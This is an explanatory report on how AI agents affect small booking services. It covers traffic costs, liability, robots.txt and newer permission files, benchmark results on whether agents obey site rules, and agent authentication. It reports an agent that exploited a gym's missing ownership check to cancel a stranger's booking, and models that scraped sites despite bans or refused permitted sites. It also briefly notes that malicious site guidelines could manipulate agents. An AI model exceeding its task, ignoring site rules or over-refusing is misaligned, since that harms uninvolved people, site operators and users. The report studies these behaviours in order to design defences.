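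Agents waiting for a cancellation could create much more traffic than agents answering questions. If 100 members' agents each checked one full class every ten seconds, they would make 864,000 requests a day, about a quarter of what PatronView received on its worst day. The server has to look up how many places are open each time, so stored copies don't help. If the agents checked every five minutes instead, the total would fall to 28,800. The agent's developer could make that change with one default setting. The vendor could remove most of the traffic by sending an alert when a place opens, though members might then race to respond.

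The closest public example of such a load comes from Wikimedia, which said in October 2026 that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its servers. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that they made hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. Wikimedia thought the traffic might have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. Its staff then had to work out who was responsible. Wikimedia's donors paid for that work, though they could not have prevented the traffic or passed on the bill. But this example involves only one company's agents and a very large public database.

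Companies that sell bot protection publish the most quoted figures on automated traffic. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting sites set terms and prices for agents, cites Imperva's estimate that automated programs made up 51% of web traffic in 2024 and more than 53% in 2025. It warns that Imperva and Cloudflare count different things and that neither separates AI agents from other automated traffic. These figures therefore don't show what share of a studio's requests comes from agents.

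Cloudflare's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent back varies a great deal. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives 73,000 to one for Anthropic in mid-2025. The ratio was about 4,600 to one by late June 2026 and fell below 2,000 in July, as Anthropic divided its traffic among several separately named programs. PatronView's owner measured 35,000 to one on his own site when Cloudflare's general figure was about 3,000. Companies that sell protection against crawlers gain from alarming numbers, but the ratio does measure something that matters to publishers, who earn money from visitors who see their pages. It is less relevant to a studio that earns money from bookings, because an agent that reads the timetable and books a place has brought the studio a sale without sending a visitor.

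The vendor could in principle charge agent companies for traffic instead of raising subscriptions. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) describes tools that demand payment from a crawler for each visit, but says that only a few early publishers are adopting them and that most have no data on what AI companies would pay. It would be simpler for a booking vendor to give each account a reasonable number of free requests and slow down or bill for the rest. The delay or charge would then fall on the member whose agent checks every ten seconds, and she can change its instructions.

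### Who answers for a lost or wrong booking

When an agent cancels a stranger's place in a gym class, the stranger is the first to lose out, because she misses the class. Her contract is with the gym, so she will probably complain there, and the gym can offer her a free class. This costs the gym little if that class has empty places. To recover the money from anyone else, the gym would have to show who was responsible.

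According to Jungco, the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney named four parties that might be liable under Australian law: the user, the developer of the software directing the agent, the developer of the AI model, and the operator of the vulnerable system. He excludes the agent itself because "software is not a legal person", as quoted in The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. There are arguments for and against holding each of the four liable.

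| Candidate | Reason to hold them liable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chose the agent, gave it an account and gains the place | May not have intended the act or known that it was possible |
| Agent developer | Decides which actions need the user's approval | May give the software away, and users can change its settings |
| Model developer | Trained the model that chose the action | Does not control which tools and accounts users connect to it |
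| Operator of the service | Could have had the server check whose booking it was | The venue did not write the software, and the vendor has no contract with its members |

Gupta writes that current Australian law does not clearly make the user, OpenClaw or the AI provider liable, and The Next Web also finds little settled law on the question. "The operator" in the fourth row could mean the gym or the company that supplies its software, which is a further point of dispute.

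*AI washing and cyber washing*, by the law firm Corrs, explains that Australia's existing consumer-protection and directors' duties laws typically apply to those who use AI within their products or services, and that developers can exclude liability by contract. This would put responsibility on the business closest to the customer. It doesn't fit the Melbourne case well, since Bird was using an agent for a private errand and was not offering a product.

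Courts may take a long time to settle who pays, because few people would hire a lawyer over something like a $10 class. A case is more likely to come from a clinic, where a cancelled appointment could delay treatment, or from a group of customers who lost places through the same flaw. Either case would depend on records of what the agent did and on whose instructions, which a small service may not keep.

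If a member pays for an agent and it books the wrong class, she has a contract with the company that supplies it, but the contract may not help her much. *AI Concierge Services*, a guide to AI travel booking by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that companies often disclaim the accuracy of information from other businesses, make the customer responsible for checking the confirmation, and limit their liability to what the customer paid for the service. That limit could be zero if the agent is free.

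Some companies also say that their AI is only a tool and has no authority to bind anyone to a booking. Morgan Lewis notes that such labels may not settle whether it has that authority, because the design of the service and what the company told the customer can matter too. A disclaimer is less convincing when the company advertises hands-free booking but its terms require the customer to verify every detail. In the United States, the FTC has said that existing law has no exemption for AI, so a false statement about a price or cancellation policy can count as misleading even if an AI wrote it.

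Even a full refund may not cover the loss if an agent books a hotel in the wrong city, because a last-minute replacement can cost three times as much. Morgan Lewis advises companies to define which errors qualify for reimbursement, how quickly a customer must report them, and whether the payment covers the replacement. Companies may want to refuse reimbursement if the customer gave wrong information or approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. The firm also recommends showing the place, date, price and cancellation terms on a final screen before a purchase. This is probably the cheapest precaution, although people in Yan's study approved many actions they might have been expected to refuse.

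The studio has no contract with the company behind a member's agent, so it will most likely treat the booking as the member's own and hold her to the 12-hour deadline. If she disputes the charge for the unused place with her bank, the studio may have to return the money and spend time arguing. A booking platform that builds in its own AI assistant can agree in advance with the AI supplier on who pays for refunds and disputed charges. No such agreement covers outside agents unless the agent company and the booking platform make one. Even then, the terms would generally give no rights to someone outside the agreement who lost her place.

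### Laws that put duties on vendors

A law could require software vendors to prevent such flaws regardless of who is liable for the agent. Britain's Software Security Code of Practice is voluntary. In the breaches survey, 22% of businesses recognised its name when asked, so probably few studio owners are demanding that their vendor follow it.

The European Union adopted two stronger laws in 2024. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software products to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A booking app would probably count as a product, but a service offered only through a website may fall outside the Act. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate someone for missing an exercise class.

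A faulty system can cost whoever runs it much more if it breaches data-protection law. Liu, He and colleagues cite a €251 million fine that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in December 2024, after a defect in access control exposed the profiles of 29 million users. A regulator would fine a gym far less, but the same kind of law could apply if a missing check let members see each other's names and bookings. A possible fine gives a vendor's customers a better reason to ask about access checks than the price of a few lost places does.

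### Sales lost by blocking agents

A studio that refuses agents avoids some of these costs but may lose bookings. Suppose it takes 1,000 bookings a month at $10 each, and agents make 100 of them. If the studio blocks agents and a quarter of those bookings go elsewhere, it loses $250 a month. The loss comes mainly from classes with empty places. In a full class, somebody from the waitlist takes the place and the studio earns the same. A studio could therefore refuse agents only for its most popular classes, where they cause the most trouble and blocking them costs it almost nothing.

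Researchers have studied the effects of blocking on publishers. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites a comparison of large news publishers by Zhao and Berman, which found lower traffic at those that blocked AI crawlers than at those that did not. This is the nearest available evidence, but gyms are very different from news publishers. Readers can get the same news from many sites, while a gym's members have already paid to use that gym. A restaurant that depends on new customers finding it through an assistant could lose more by blocking than a gym would.

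Blocking can also shut out more than the owner intends. According to *terms.txt*, Google uses the same crawler for search and its AI products, so a site cannot refuse the AI use without giving up its place in the search results. Google supplies about 88% of the visitors referred to sites.

A temporary block may also last longer than planned. Chen and colleagues made test pages return errors, including "access forbidden", and then restored them. Anthropic's service did not request the restored pages again during the test, which ran for up to about 11 hours, and kept telling users that the pages were broken. A studio that turned assistants away for an hour during the Tuesday rush could be missing from some answers for the rest of the day.

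The studio bears these losses because it can't recover them from customers who have gone elsewhere. The vendor could limit the losses most cheaply by letting each venue decide what agents may do, such as reading the timetable but not booking the busiest classes. Most studios could not build such a control, and many vendors may not think of it until venues complain.

### Should operators or agent companies pay?

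People who think operators should pay can point out that enforcing rules on the server was standard advice long before AI agents existed. Without that enforcement, a spiteful member could always have cancelled other people's places. An agent that exposes the flaw while booking a class does less damage than a thief who finds it first. If agent companies had to compensate everyone affected, vendors would have even less reason to repair their software, which would stay open to anyone using an agent from a company that refused to pay.

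The public also has an interest in automated access. Noble (2026), in *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, lists uses of automated tools for reading the web, including journalism, preserving old pages and comparing prices. She accepts that AI bots can strain sites or take them offline, and that some sites can't afford better systems, but she objects to locking down public pages in response. If sites charged for every automated visit, the nurse whose agent books one class while she is on shift would have to pay too.

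The opposing argument is that small operators took precautions that were sensible at the time. Spending $1,000 to stop something that happened once in five years would have been a waste. Agents made such problems more likely, and their makers earn money from them while the gym gets the same subscription as before. Chen and colleagues write that the costs of AI search agents fall on "parties with no say in them", and Wikimedia's engineers similarly complained that "our content is free, our infrastructure is not".

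This side also has a practical argument, because an agent company can change its product once and protect every service its agents visit, including home-made sites that nobody maintains. Repairing the small services themselves means persuading thousands of vendors and owners to act separately. But an agent company can't enforce a seven-day rule that no one has told it about, and its change would not affect open-source agents that people run with a different model.

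Neither side is right about all four costs. The vendor should pay to repair a missing ownership check, because the flaw is dangerous whoever finds it and the vendor can fix it once for everyone. An agent's developer is better placed to stop the agent from testing a suspected flaw on a stranger's booking or checking a full class every ten seconds. When the only problem is that agents book faster than people, neither the vendor nor the developer has made a mistake, and the studio has to decide whether it still wants to give places to whoever books first.

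How much each should contribute is harder to say, because nobody has published figures for booking services on what share of requests comes from agents, what vendors have spent on repairs that agents made necessary, how many customers have lost places, or how many extra bookings agents have brought in. Booking vendors could work out some of this from their server logs and support records, but a vendor that published a count of wrongly cancelled places would draw attention to its own flaw.

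## Published rules for agents and whether they are followed

An agent company needs to know about the studio's seven-day booking limit to build it in, so the studio could publish the limit where agents will find it. Since 1994, websites have had a place for such notices in robots.txt, a file that states which pages automated visitors may fetch. In July 2025, 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*).

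### What robots.txt can express

The RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the current standard for the file, divides it into groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and then lists the addresses they may or may not fetch. The studio's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /classes/
Allow: /classes/timetable
```

GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, is asked to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name. Those crawlers may read the timetable but not the other pages about classes, because the longest matching rule applies.

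Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, describe another rule that an owner could easily overlook. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group altogether. Suppose the studio adds a group for ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it, and bans it only from the photo gallery. ChatGPT-User may now read every page about classes, because the owner did not repeat the asterisk group's ban on those pages in the new group.

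Under the standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the file's rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A program that ignores them still receives the page unless the server refuses to send it.

Even an agent that obeys robots.txt would learn little from it about booking. The file can only allow or disallow an address for a named program. The studio could disallow the address that receives bookings, but that would also stop the nurse's agent from booking her one place while she is on shift. If the same address accepts both bookings and cancellations, the file cannot allow one and disallow the other. It also cannot express "one place per member", "seven days ahead" or "only your own booking". Some sites add a line specifying a pause between requests, but not all crawlers support it.

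### Newer files for AI

Several proposals try to give AI systems more information. The best known is llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024 and revised in August 2026. It is a short summary of a site with links to its main pages, so the studio's file could link to the timetable, prices and cancellation terms. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, stresses that the file "grants nothing and blocks nothing". Site owners have started using it for other purposes anyway. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that, of about 584,000 files, 44.9% give an address for agents to use and 6.6% include language about usage or rights. The specification mentions neither, so an agent has no fixed format to look for.

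The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences, which cover what AI companies may do with content once they have it, such as training a model on it. In June 2026, *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) still described the plan to state these preferences in robots.txt and in HTTP headers (the lines of information that accompany a web page) as a proposal. A studio has little reason to care whether a model trains on its timetable, and a preference about training would not affect bookings.

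Cardillo's own draft would put similar preferences, licensing terms and rules for particular agents in a file called ai.txt. The draft is an individual's submission to the IETF and expires on 14 December 2026. At least two other proposals use the same name, so an owner who decided to publish an ai.txt would first have to choose which one to follow. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes one from the company Spawning AI. It covers training, and an AI system would check it when downloading an image or other media. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which attaches rules to actions such as indexing and summarising.

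The agents.txt proposal in *Towards an Agent-First Web* addresses the studio's problem more directly, because it would let a site set different rules for different kinds of agent. Agents would use request headers to state who they are, whom they represent and what they intend to do. Like robots.txt, this depends on honesty, although the paper presents it as a replacement for that "honor system". It works for a declared agent, one that truthfully tells the site that it is automated and who runs it, but an agent that misstates its purpose could claim more generous terms.

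### How agent-permissions.json would work

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which deals with what agents do on a page. They name scheduling and booking sites among those it would suit. An agent would use it as follows:

1. It looks for the file at a standard location, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json. A page can also link to its own version, which replaces the general one for that page.
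2. It reads the rules for page elements. Each rule names an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, identifies the buttons or links concerned, and allows or forbids the action.
3. It checks for conditions on those actions. The site can limit how often an agent acts, how many requests it makes at once and at what times of day, or require a person's approval first.
4. It reads the guidelines, which are sentences in ordinary language marked "MUST", "MUST NOT", "SHOULD" or "SHOULD NOT". They cover conduct that the site can't tie to one button, such as bulk booking.
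5. It looks for a listed API. If the site offers one for the task, the agent should use that in preference to the page.

The rules for page elements have an advantage over terms and conditions because the agent's developer can enforce them with ordinary code. The software that operates the browser checks the file before each click and blocks the click if the file forbids it, regardless of the language model's output. Marro and colleagues wrote a library that does this, and a tool that turns an owner's plain-language instructions into the file.

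The element rules would not cover every agent. An agent that sends requests straight to the API never clicks the "Book" button, so a rule about that button doesn't affect it. Only the guidelines would apply, and those depend on the model's judgement. Marro and colleagues also warn that a malicious site could use guidelines to manipulate agents, and advise developers to treat guidelines as untrusted text. An agent built on that advice might give less weight to the studio's honest instructions.

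A policy for the studio could fit in seven sentences. The table shows where each would go in the file and whether the server could check compliance with it without the agent's help.

| Instruction to agents | Place in the file | Can the server check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check a full class no more than once every five minutes | Limit on pace | Yes, by counting each account's requests |
| Book one place per class, only for the member whose account you are using | Guideline | Yes |
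| Book no more than seven days ahead | Guideline | Yes |
| Cancel or change only that member's bookings | Guideline | Yes |
| Show her the class, the time and the cancellation deadline, and get her approval, before you book | Human approval | No |
| Reserve only classes she has said she expects to attend | Guideline | No, though it can count missed classes |
| If the site seems to allow something forbidden here, report it and do not try it | Guideline | Only after the agent has tried |

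The instructions about approval and intentions are the best reason to publish the policy, because they cover what happens between the member and her agent, which never reaches the studio's server. The last instruction might have saved the stranger's place in Melbourne if the agent had read and followed it.

### How many sites publish rules

Most sites have not published rules for AI agents. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and found that robots.txt was still the main way of giving crawlers permissions. AI-specific permission files were starting to appear, especially on technology sites. Some llms.txt files linked to pages that the site asked crawlers to avoid in its other rules.

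According to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests*, Originality.ai monitored more than three million websites and found that the number with an llms.txt file rose from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026, about 1.2% of the total. Only 397 sites had an ai.txt. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found an llms.txt on 28% of domains that used analytics from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. The owners of those domains probably care much more than most about being visible to AI, so the lower figure is a better guide to an ordinary small business.

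On 7 October 2026, Mehri and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of a random sample of 600 young software and finance companies backed by the investor Y Combinator. Of the 569 sites with a usable result, 467 (82%) did not name any AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and five blocked a program that fetches pages at a user's request. Twenty-six sites had a different kind of notice, a line stating whether AI systems may use the content for search, answers or training.

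These companies want people to find them, but publishers evidently do write rules when they see valuable text to protect. *terms.txt* cites an audit of 14,000 domains whose text AI developers had used for training. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from covering almost none of the text from the most actively maintained sites to covering more than a quarter of it.

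None of these studies sampled gyms or booking vendors. The closest may be webhosting.today's *We Audited the AI Crawl Posture of Hosting Companies* (2026), because hosting companies run websites for many small businesses. Of the 573 companies whose own robots.txt the auditors could read, 90% stated no policy on AI. Gym owners are probably no more likely to state one.

An agent can also read the terms that a business publishes for its human customers, but these are often too vague to settle a decision. If the terms say "cancel in good time", an agent deciding 11 hours before a class can't tell whether it is too late to cancel. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 online shops with an automated set of rules and found that only 18 published enough to work out the full price, including tax. The true number is probably higher, because an AI reviewer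 agreed with only 62% of a sample of the verdicts on terms, and most of the errors made shops look less clear than they were.

Some sites also prevent agents that identify themselves as automated from reading their terms. In a study by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, two programs that openly identified themselves this way tried the home pages of 555 merchant sites. Neither program could read the page at 105 sites, or 19%. The share was 8% among sports and venue sites and 43% among the 35 travel sites. An owner who blocks every declared agent at the home page cannot expect those agents to follow a policy they cannot reach.

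### Whether AI services look for the rules

Publishing llms.txt currently seems to achieve little. Linehan found that 97% of the files in her study received no requests in May 2026. *The File Nobody Watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports Google's statement that no AI system formally uses the file, though an agent might still read one during a task. The file's format, a simple text markup called Markdown, is also a problem. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's service downloaded Markdown files and then rejected them unless the server labelled them as plain text.

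AI services vary more in how they treat robots.txt. The table shows what Chen and colleagues found between September and November 2026 for the services that answer questions through each company's API. The last two rows cover Retry-After, a header that specifies how long a client should wait before sending another request to a busy server.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the program gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | That of an ordinary browser |
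| Requests for robots.txt | None seen | Within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | None that the researchers could identify |
| "Unavailable, wait ten seconds" | Retried too soon | Did not retry | Sent several overlapping requests |
| "Too many requests, wait ten seconds" | Did not retry | Did not retry | Sent several overlapping requests |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their test sites allowed every crawler to read every page, so the experiment shows which services requested the file but not how they would have responded to a ban. Still, a service that never requests the file cannot detect a ban in it. The evidence on xAI is slightly weaker because its program looked like a browser, so the researchers could not have recognised any request it made for robots.txt. The disguise also leaves site owners without a crawler name to use in a rule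 for it.

Anthropic's service reread robots.txt after 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule would reach it in about an hour. In a separate test of ten consumer apps, one clearly requested the file before its first page, five did not, two were unclear, and two fetched no page.

The HTTP standard does not require clients to act on Retry-After, and none of these services did. If the studio's server is overloaded at seven on Tuesday, a service that gives up adds no further load, but the member doesn't get her answer. A service that sends several requests at once makes the overload worse. These services only look things up, so an agent built for booking could handle a busy server better or worse.

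These services may also be unable to read the studio's terms even if they fetch the right page. None of the three could read text that a page adds with JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser. They would find almost no text on a booking page that loads its timetable and cancellation terms this way. The vendor can easily fix this by including the terms in the page itself.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested traditional scrapers and AI crawlers by changing robots.txt on 36 websites over 40 days. Chen and colleagues report that compliance fell as the instructions became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

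### Whether a fetch for one user is crawling

OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates each request and the program does not crawl automatically. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt, and makes no exception for pages that a user asked for. xAI does not state a position in its documentation.

The standard is compatible with both views. It defines crawlers as "automated clients" and gives the example of search engines that follow links to build an index, but it does not mention a program that fetches one page because someone asked a question.

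OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive. A member's browser doesn't check robots.txt when she opens the timetable, and it seems odd to apply a stricter rule because she asked an assistant to look. *Towards an Agent-First Web* argues more generally that an agent acting for a person should have the same access as that person, with limits on how fast it can make requests.

However, a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it, whereas an AI service, as Chen and colleagues point out, passes the page to software, which arguably brings the service under robots.txt. The service also reuses stored pages for other customers, so "one user, one fetch" is a poor description, and the service looks more like a search engine with a small, temporary index.

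For a booking site, what the agent does matters more than who started the request. An agent that checks a full class every ten seconds all night is working for one member, but its traffic looks like that of a crawler that sends too many requests. If it then cancels a stranger's place, robots.txt has no rule that covers this, whichever company is right.

### Reading the rules and following them

Agents that do read a site's rules often break them. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) measured this on 1,895 popular websites, 1,626 of which banned automated copying (scraping) in their robots.txt, terms of service or both. The researchers told six AI models to scrape each site's landing page and varied the rest of the prompt. A model counted as complying with a ban only if it fetched no ordinary page from the site. The researchers also gave 180 people a similar choice, using a button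 that would scrape each site.

| What the instructions added | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | 48.9% |
| Links to robots.txt and the terms | 14.2% | 41.5% | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| The full text of both | 73.9% | 83.6% | 75.2% | – |
| The full text and a strong legal warning | 60.6% | 85.9% | 85.7% | 65.1% |
| An order to ignore both | 11.7% | 99.7% | 41.6% | – |

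With the links, GPT-5.2 fetched robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, but complied in only 14.2% of cases. People opened the terms less often (38.9% of cases). Across the experiment, they complied more often when they had read the terms (67.1%) than when they had not (55.7%).

The reasons the models gave partly explain the gap. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of violations in which the model gave a reason 535 times. In about 70% of these, it had found no ban in robots.txt, took that as permission and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms as allowing scraping. This is consistent with where the websites had put their bans, since 1,024 of the 1,626 stated them only in their terms. If the studio bans automated booking in its membership terms but leaves robots.txt open to everyone, an agent may well conclude that it has permission.

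Most models complied much more often when the prompt included the full text, much as agents in the simulated workplaces obeyed a rule more often when the user had stated it. Qwen3 Max was an exception, complying with 2.9% of bans when it had the full text and 13.8% after the legal warning.

Claude's 99.7% in the last row is weak evidence that it follows each site's rules, because when told to ignore the rules, it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that had no ban. It seems to have reacted to the suspicious wording without checking what each site allowed. People were overcautious too, and declined to scrape 39% of the permitted sites even with no mention of rules. An agent that refuses everything is a problem for a business that wants bookings.

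ScrapeBench probably overstates how often agents would break the studio's policy. The models could comply only by refusing the whole task, whereas an agent can usually book a class within the studio's rules. A model might also reasonably treat loading one landing page as harmless, since any browser does it. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The finding that opening a document of rules had so little effect still matters for the studio, because publishing a policy can only give agents a document to open.

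### What a published policy can do for the studio

How useful a policy is depends on whether partial compliance helps, as it does with traffic. If 100 agents each check a full class every ten seconds, they send the studio's vendor 864,000 requests a day. If half of them read the policy and slow down to once every five minutes, the total falls by nearly half, to about 446,000.

An opening time can become less fair when only some agents follow it, because it in effect penalises the members whose agents do. Suppose a studio's server does not check the seven-day limit, and 40 members' agents want the 20 places in a class. Thirty agents follow the published rule and wait. The other ten book eight days before the class and all get in, which leaves ten places for the thirty that waited. A member whose agent waited now has a one-in-three chance of a place, compared with an average of one in two if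 the server had enforced the limit.

If the studio's server doesn't check who owns a booking, a single agent that ignores the policy can cancel a stranger's booking. Publishing "cancel only your own bookings" in agent-permissions.json might reduce accidents, but bookings would be safe only if every member's agent found the file, understood it and followed it. An ownership check on the server protects bookings even from agents whose developers have never heard of the file. The studio could use signed requests to identify whose agent it is dealing with, but the server would still need to check what that agent is allowed to do.

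The policy takes very little effort, so the studio may as well have one for the things its server can't check, such as whether the member approved the booking. It would make most sense for the vendor to write the file. When an owner types "seven days" into the settings, the vendor's software could use that number in both the server's check and the published policy, so the two always match. The server could also give the reason whenever it refuses a request. An agent that never looked for the policy would still receive the message "Booking for this class opens on Tuesday at seven", and could wait until then.

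## Agent authentication and the right to refuse an agent

To apply different rules to different agents, a studio has to know which agent sent a request. The name in the request header is poor evidence, because any program can send the name ChatGPT-User. Agent authentication adds cryptographic proof of which operator (the company or person running the agent) the request came from. The main proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard under which automated visitors sign their web requests.

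### How Web Bot Auth works

The scheme uses a pair of linked keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A signed request to the studio would go through five steps:

1. The agent's operator creates the two keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website, which ties the key to that website's owner.
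3. For each request, the agent's software selects certain parts, adds the time and an expiry time, and signs the result with the private key. The signature travels in the request's headers.
4. The studio's server, or a security network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if the signature has expired or if anyone has changed the signed parts.
5. The site decides what to do with the request. It can answer normally, limit the agent to certain pages, slow it down or refuse.

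In simplified form, the added headers might look like this:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796108400; expires=1796108460;
  keyid="key-7"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature itself):
```

The first header points to the operator's website. The second lists what the signature covers, when the agent made it, when it expires and which key to use. "@authority" is the address of the site receiving the request. If *m* is the text assembled from these parts, the agent computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*) and the site computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*). Someone who copies the signature can't use it at a clinic, because *m* contains the studio's address. They can reuse it at the studio, but it expires within a minute.

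This signature does not cover the class or the action, so it would be equally valid on a booking and a cancellation. The operator can sign more of the request, but the signature would still show only that this operator's agent sent it.

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for how bots should use HTTP message signatures, a method that became an IETF standard in 2024. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) calls Web Bot Auth an emerging mechanism and reports that bot-detection companies have begun to implement it. Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, runs a programme that recognises signed agents. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division added signing to a browser for agent developers later that year. A small booking vendor would probably first encounter the scheme as a setting in a service like Cloudflare's.

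A valid signature doesn't prove that an AI agent is at work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity. It proposes giving visitors short reading puzzles that language models can solve and simple scripts can't. Eight models answered with 96.5% accuracy. The method might suit a service that wants to reserve its capacity for agents, but a studio has little reason to prefer a member's AI agent to a script that books the same class.

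### Whom the agent serves and what it may do

One operator could run agents for many members, so the studio also needs to know which member an agent is acting for. An agent often logs in as the user, and the site can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do and remains identifiable as an agent.

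A delegation token can carry that proof. Services usually issue one through OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account on another. If the nurse wants an agent to book her classes, the agent sends her to the booking vendor's login page. There she signs in without showing the agent her password, and chooses whether to let it see her timetable and make bookings for the next 30 days. If she agrees, the vendor gives the agent a token, a string of characters that stands for her approval, and the agent attaches it to each request. The server rejects any request outside the approval, such as a cancellation. She can later revoke the token without changing her password.

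The token works only if the vendor has built this system and the agent uses it. South warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls that services place on their APIs. According to *Educated Guesswork*, a blog on internet technology, an agent that shares the user's passwords and cookies (the small files that keep her logged in) is "basically the user" as far as the site can tell, while one that shares neither is "just another Web client".

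Tokens also depend partly on the judgement of the person who approves them. South expects agents to request permission so often that people will approve by reflex, which is consistent with how participants behaved in Yan's experiment. If the nurse's agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second agent should have narrower permissions, but South finds no clear mechanism to ensure this. If a service lets any program register for credentials, the token may reliably identify the nurse but not the agent's operator.

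Payment protocols record permission more specifically. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates, which are digital records of what a buyer has authorised. An Intent Mandate might authorise an agent to buy a Tuesday class for no more than $10. A Cart Mandate covers the particular class and price the agent found. The merchant signs the checkout it offers, and the protocol describes how to combine the mandates and receipts in a dispute. Card networks have added their own ways to identify agents and record what shoppers authorised.

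These records would help the studio if a member denied approving a $10 charge. But as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues explain, a signed cart does not show that its contents matched what the person asked for. An agent could misread "the Tuesday class I usually go to" and produce a valid mandate for the wrong class. The protocols also work only with merchants that have adopted them. If the monthly fee covers classes, booking one involves no payment and so no mandate, unless the studio charges a deposit.

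### Why a signature would not have fixed the gym

The three schemes answer different questions about an agent.

| | Who runs it? | Whom does it serve? | What may it do? | Does it behave well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delegation token | Only if the vendor has verified the agent's operator | Yes | Yes, by type of action | No |
| Payment mandate | Not by itself | Yes, for a purchase | Yes, for a purchase | No |

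None of them resolves the last question, because a site can judge an agent's conduct only by observing it. Signatures make those observations more useful. If one operator's agents check full classes every ten seconds, the vendor can slow that operator's requests without affecting other operators, and it knows whom to contact.

The gym in Melbourne needed a different check. A server should accept an agent's request to cancel a booking only if three things are true:

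- the signature is valid
- the token allows the agent to cancel bookings for this member
- the booking belongs to this member.

Andrew Bird's agent could have met the first two conditions, since Bird was a real member and members are allowed to cancel. The gym's software reportedly lacked the third, a check on whose booking was being cancelled. Permission to cancel bookings covers a type of action, so without that check the server will let a member cancel anyone's booking. With it, the stranger would have kept the place even if the agent had been anonymous. A signature might have helped the gym investigate afterward, but people can run OpenClaw themselves, so the signature could have named Bird as the operator, and his account already identified him.

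### Whether it pays an agent to declare itself

If sites refuse agents that identify themselves and serve those that don't, honest agent operators lose customers. Two sets of measurements suggest that many sites treat declared agents badly.

In the census by de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, 18.9% of the home pages were unreadable to both declared programs, one that only fetched pages and one that ran a full browser without concealing that it was automated. The share was 29% for retail and 43% for travel, but the travel figure covers only 35 sites and has a sampling error of about 16 percentage points either way. All 555 sites belong to merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients, so they are not a sample of small services. A neighbourhood gym, for example, may have weaker bot protection or none. Because the figures cover only the declared programs, they can't show whether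 a site objected to the name a program declared or would have rejected any automated visitor.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, isolated the effect of the name that software gives when it requests a page. Their software requested each page several times within a minute or two, from the same place and with the same technical characteristics, and changed only its name, from the Chrome browser to an AI agent. Pages also change by themselves, for instance when adverts rotate, so the researchers compared the Chrome copies with one another and counted only larger differences. This kept false alarms below 1%, and the method still found 97% of the differences planted as a test.

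Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 74% sent the same page to a program calling itself ChatGPT-User, 5% sent an altered page and 21% refused. The refusal rate ranged from 18% to 28% depending on the AI name, compared with 5.7% for an unknown bot and 0.5% for the Firefox browser. The study, which also covered less popular sites, reports that about one in five sites refused a declared AI agent.

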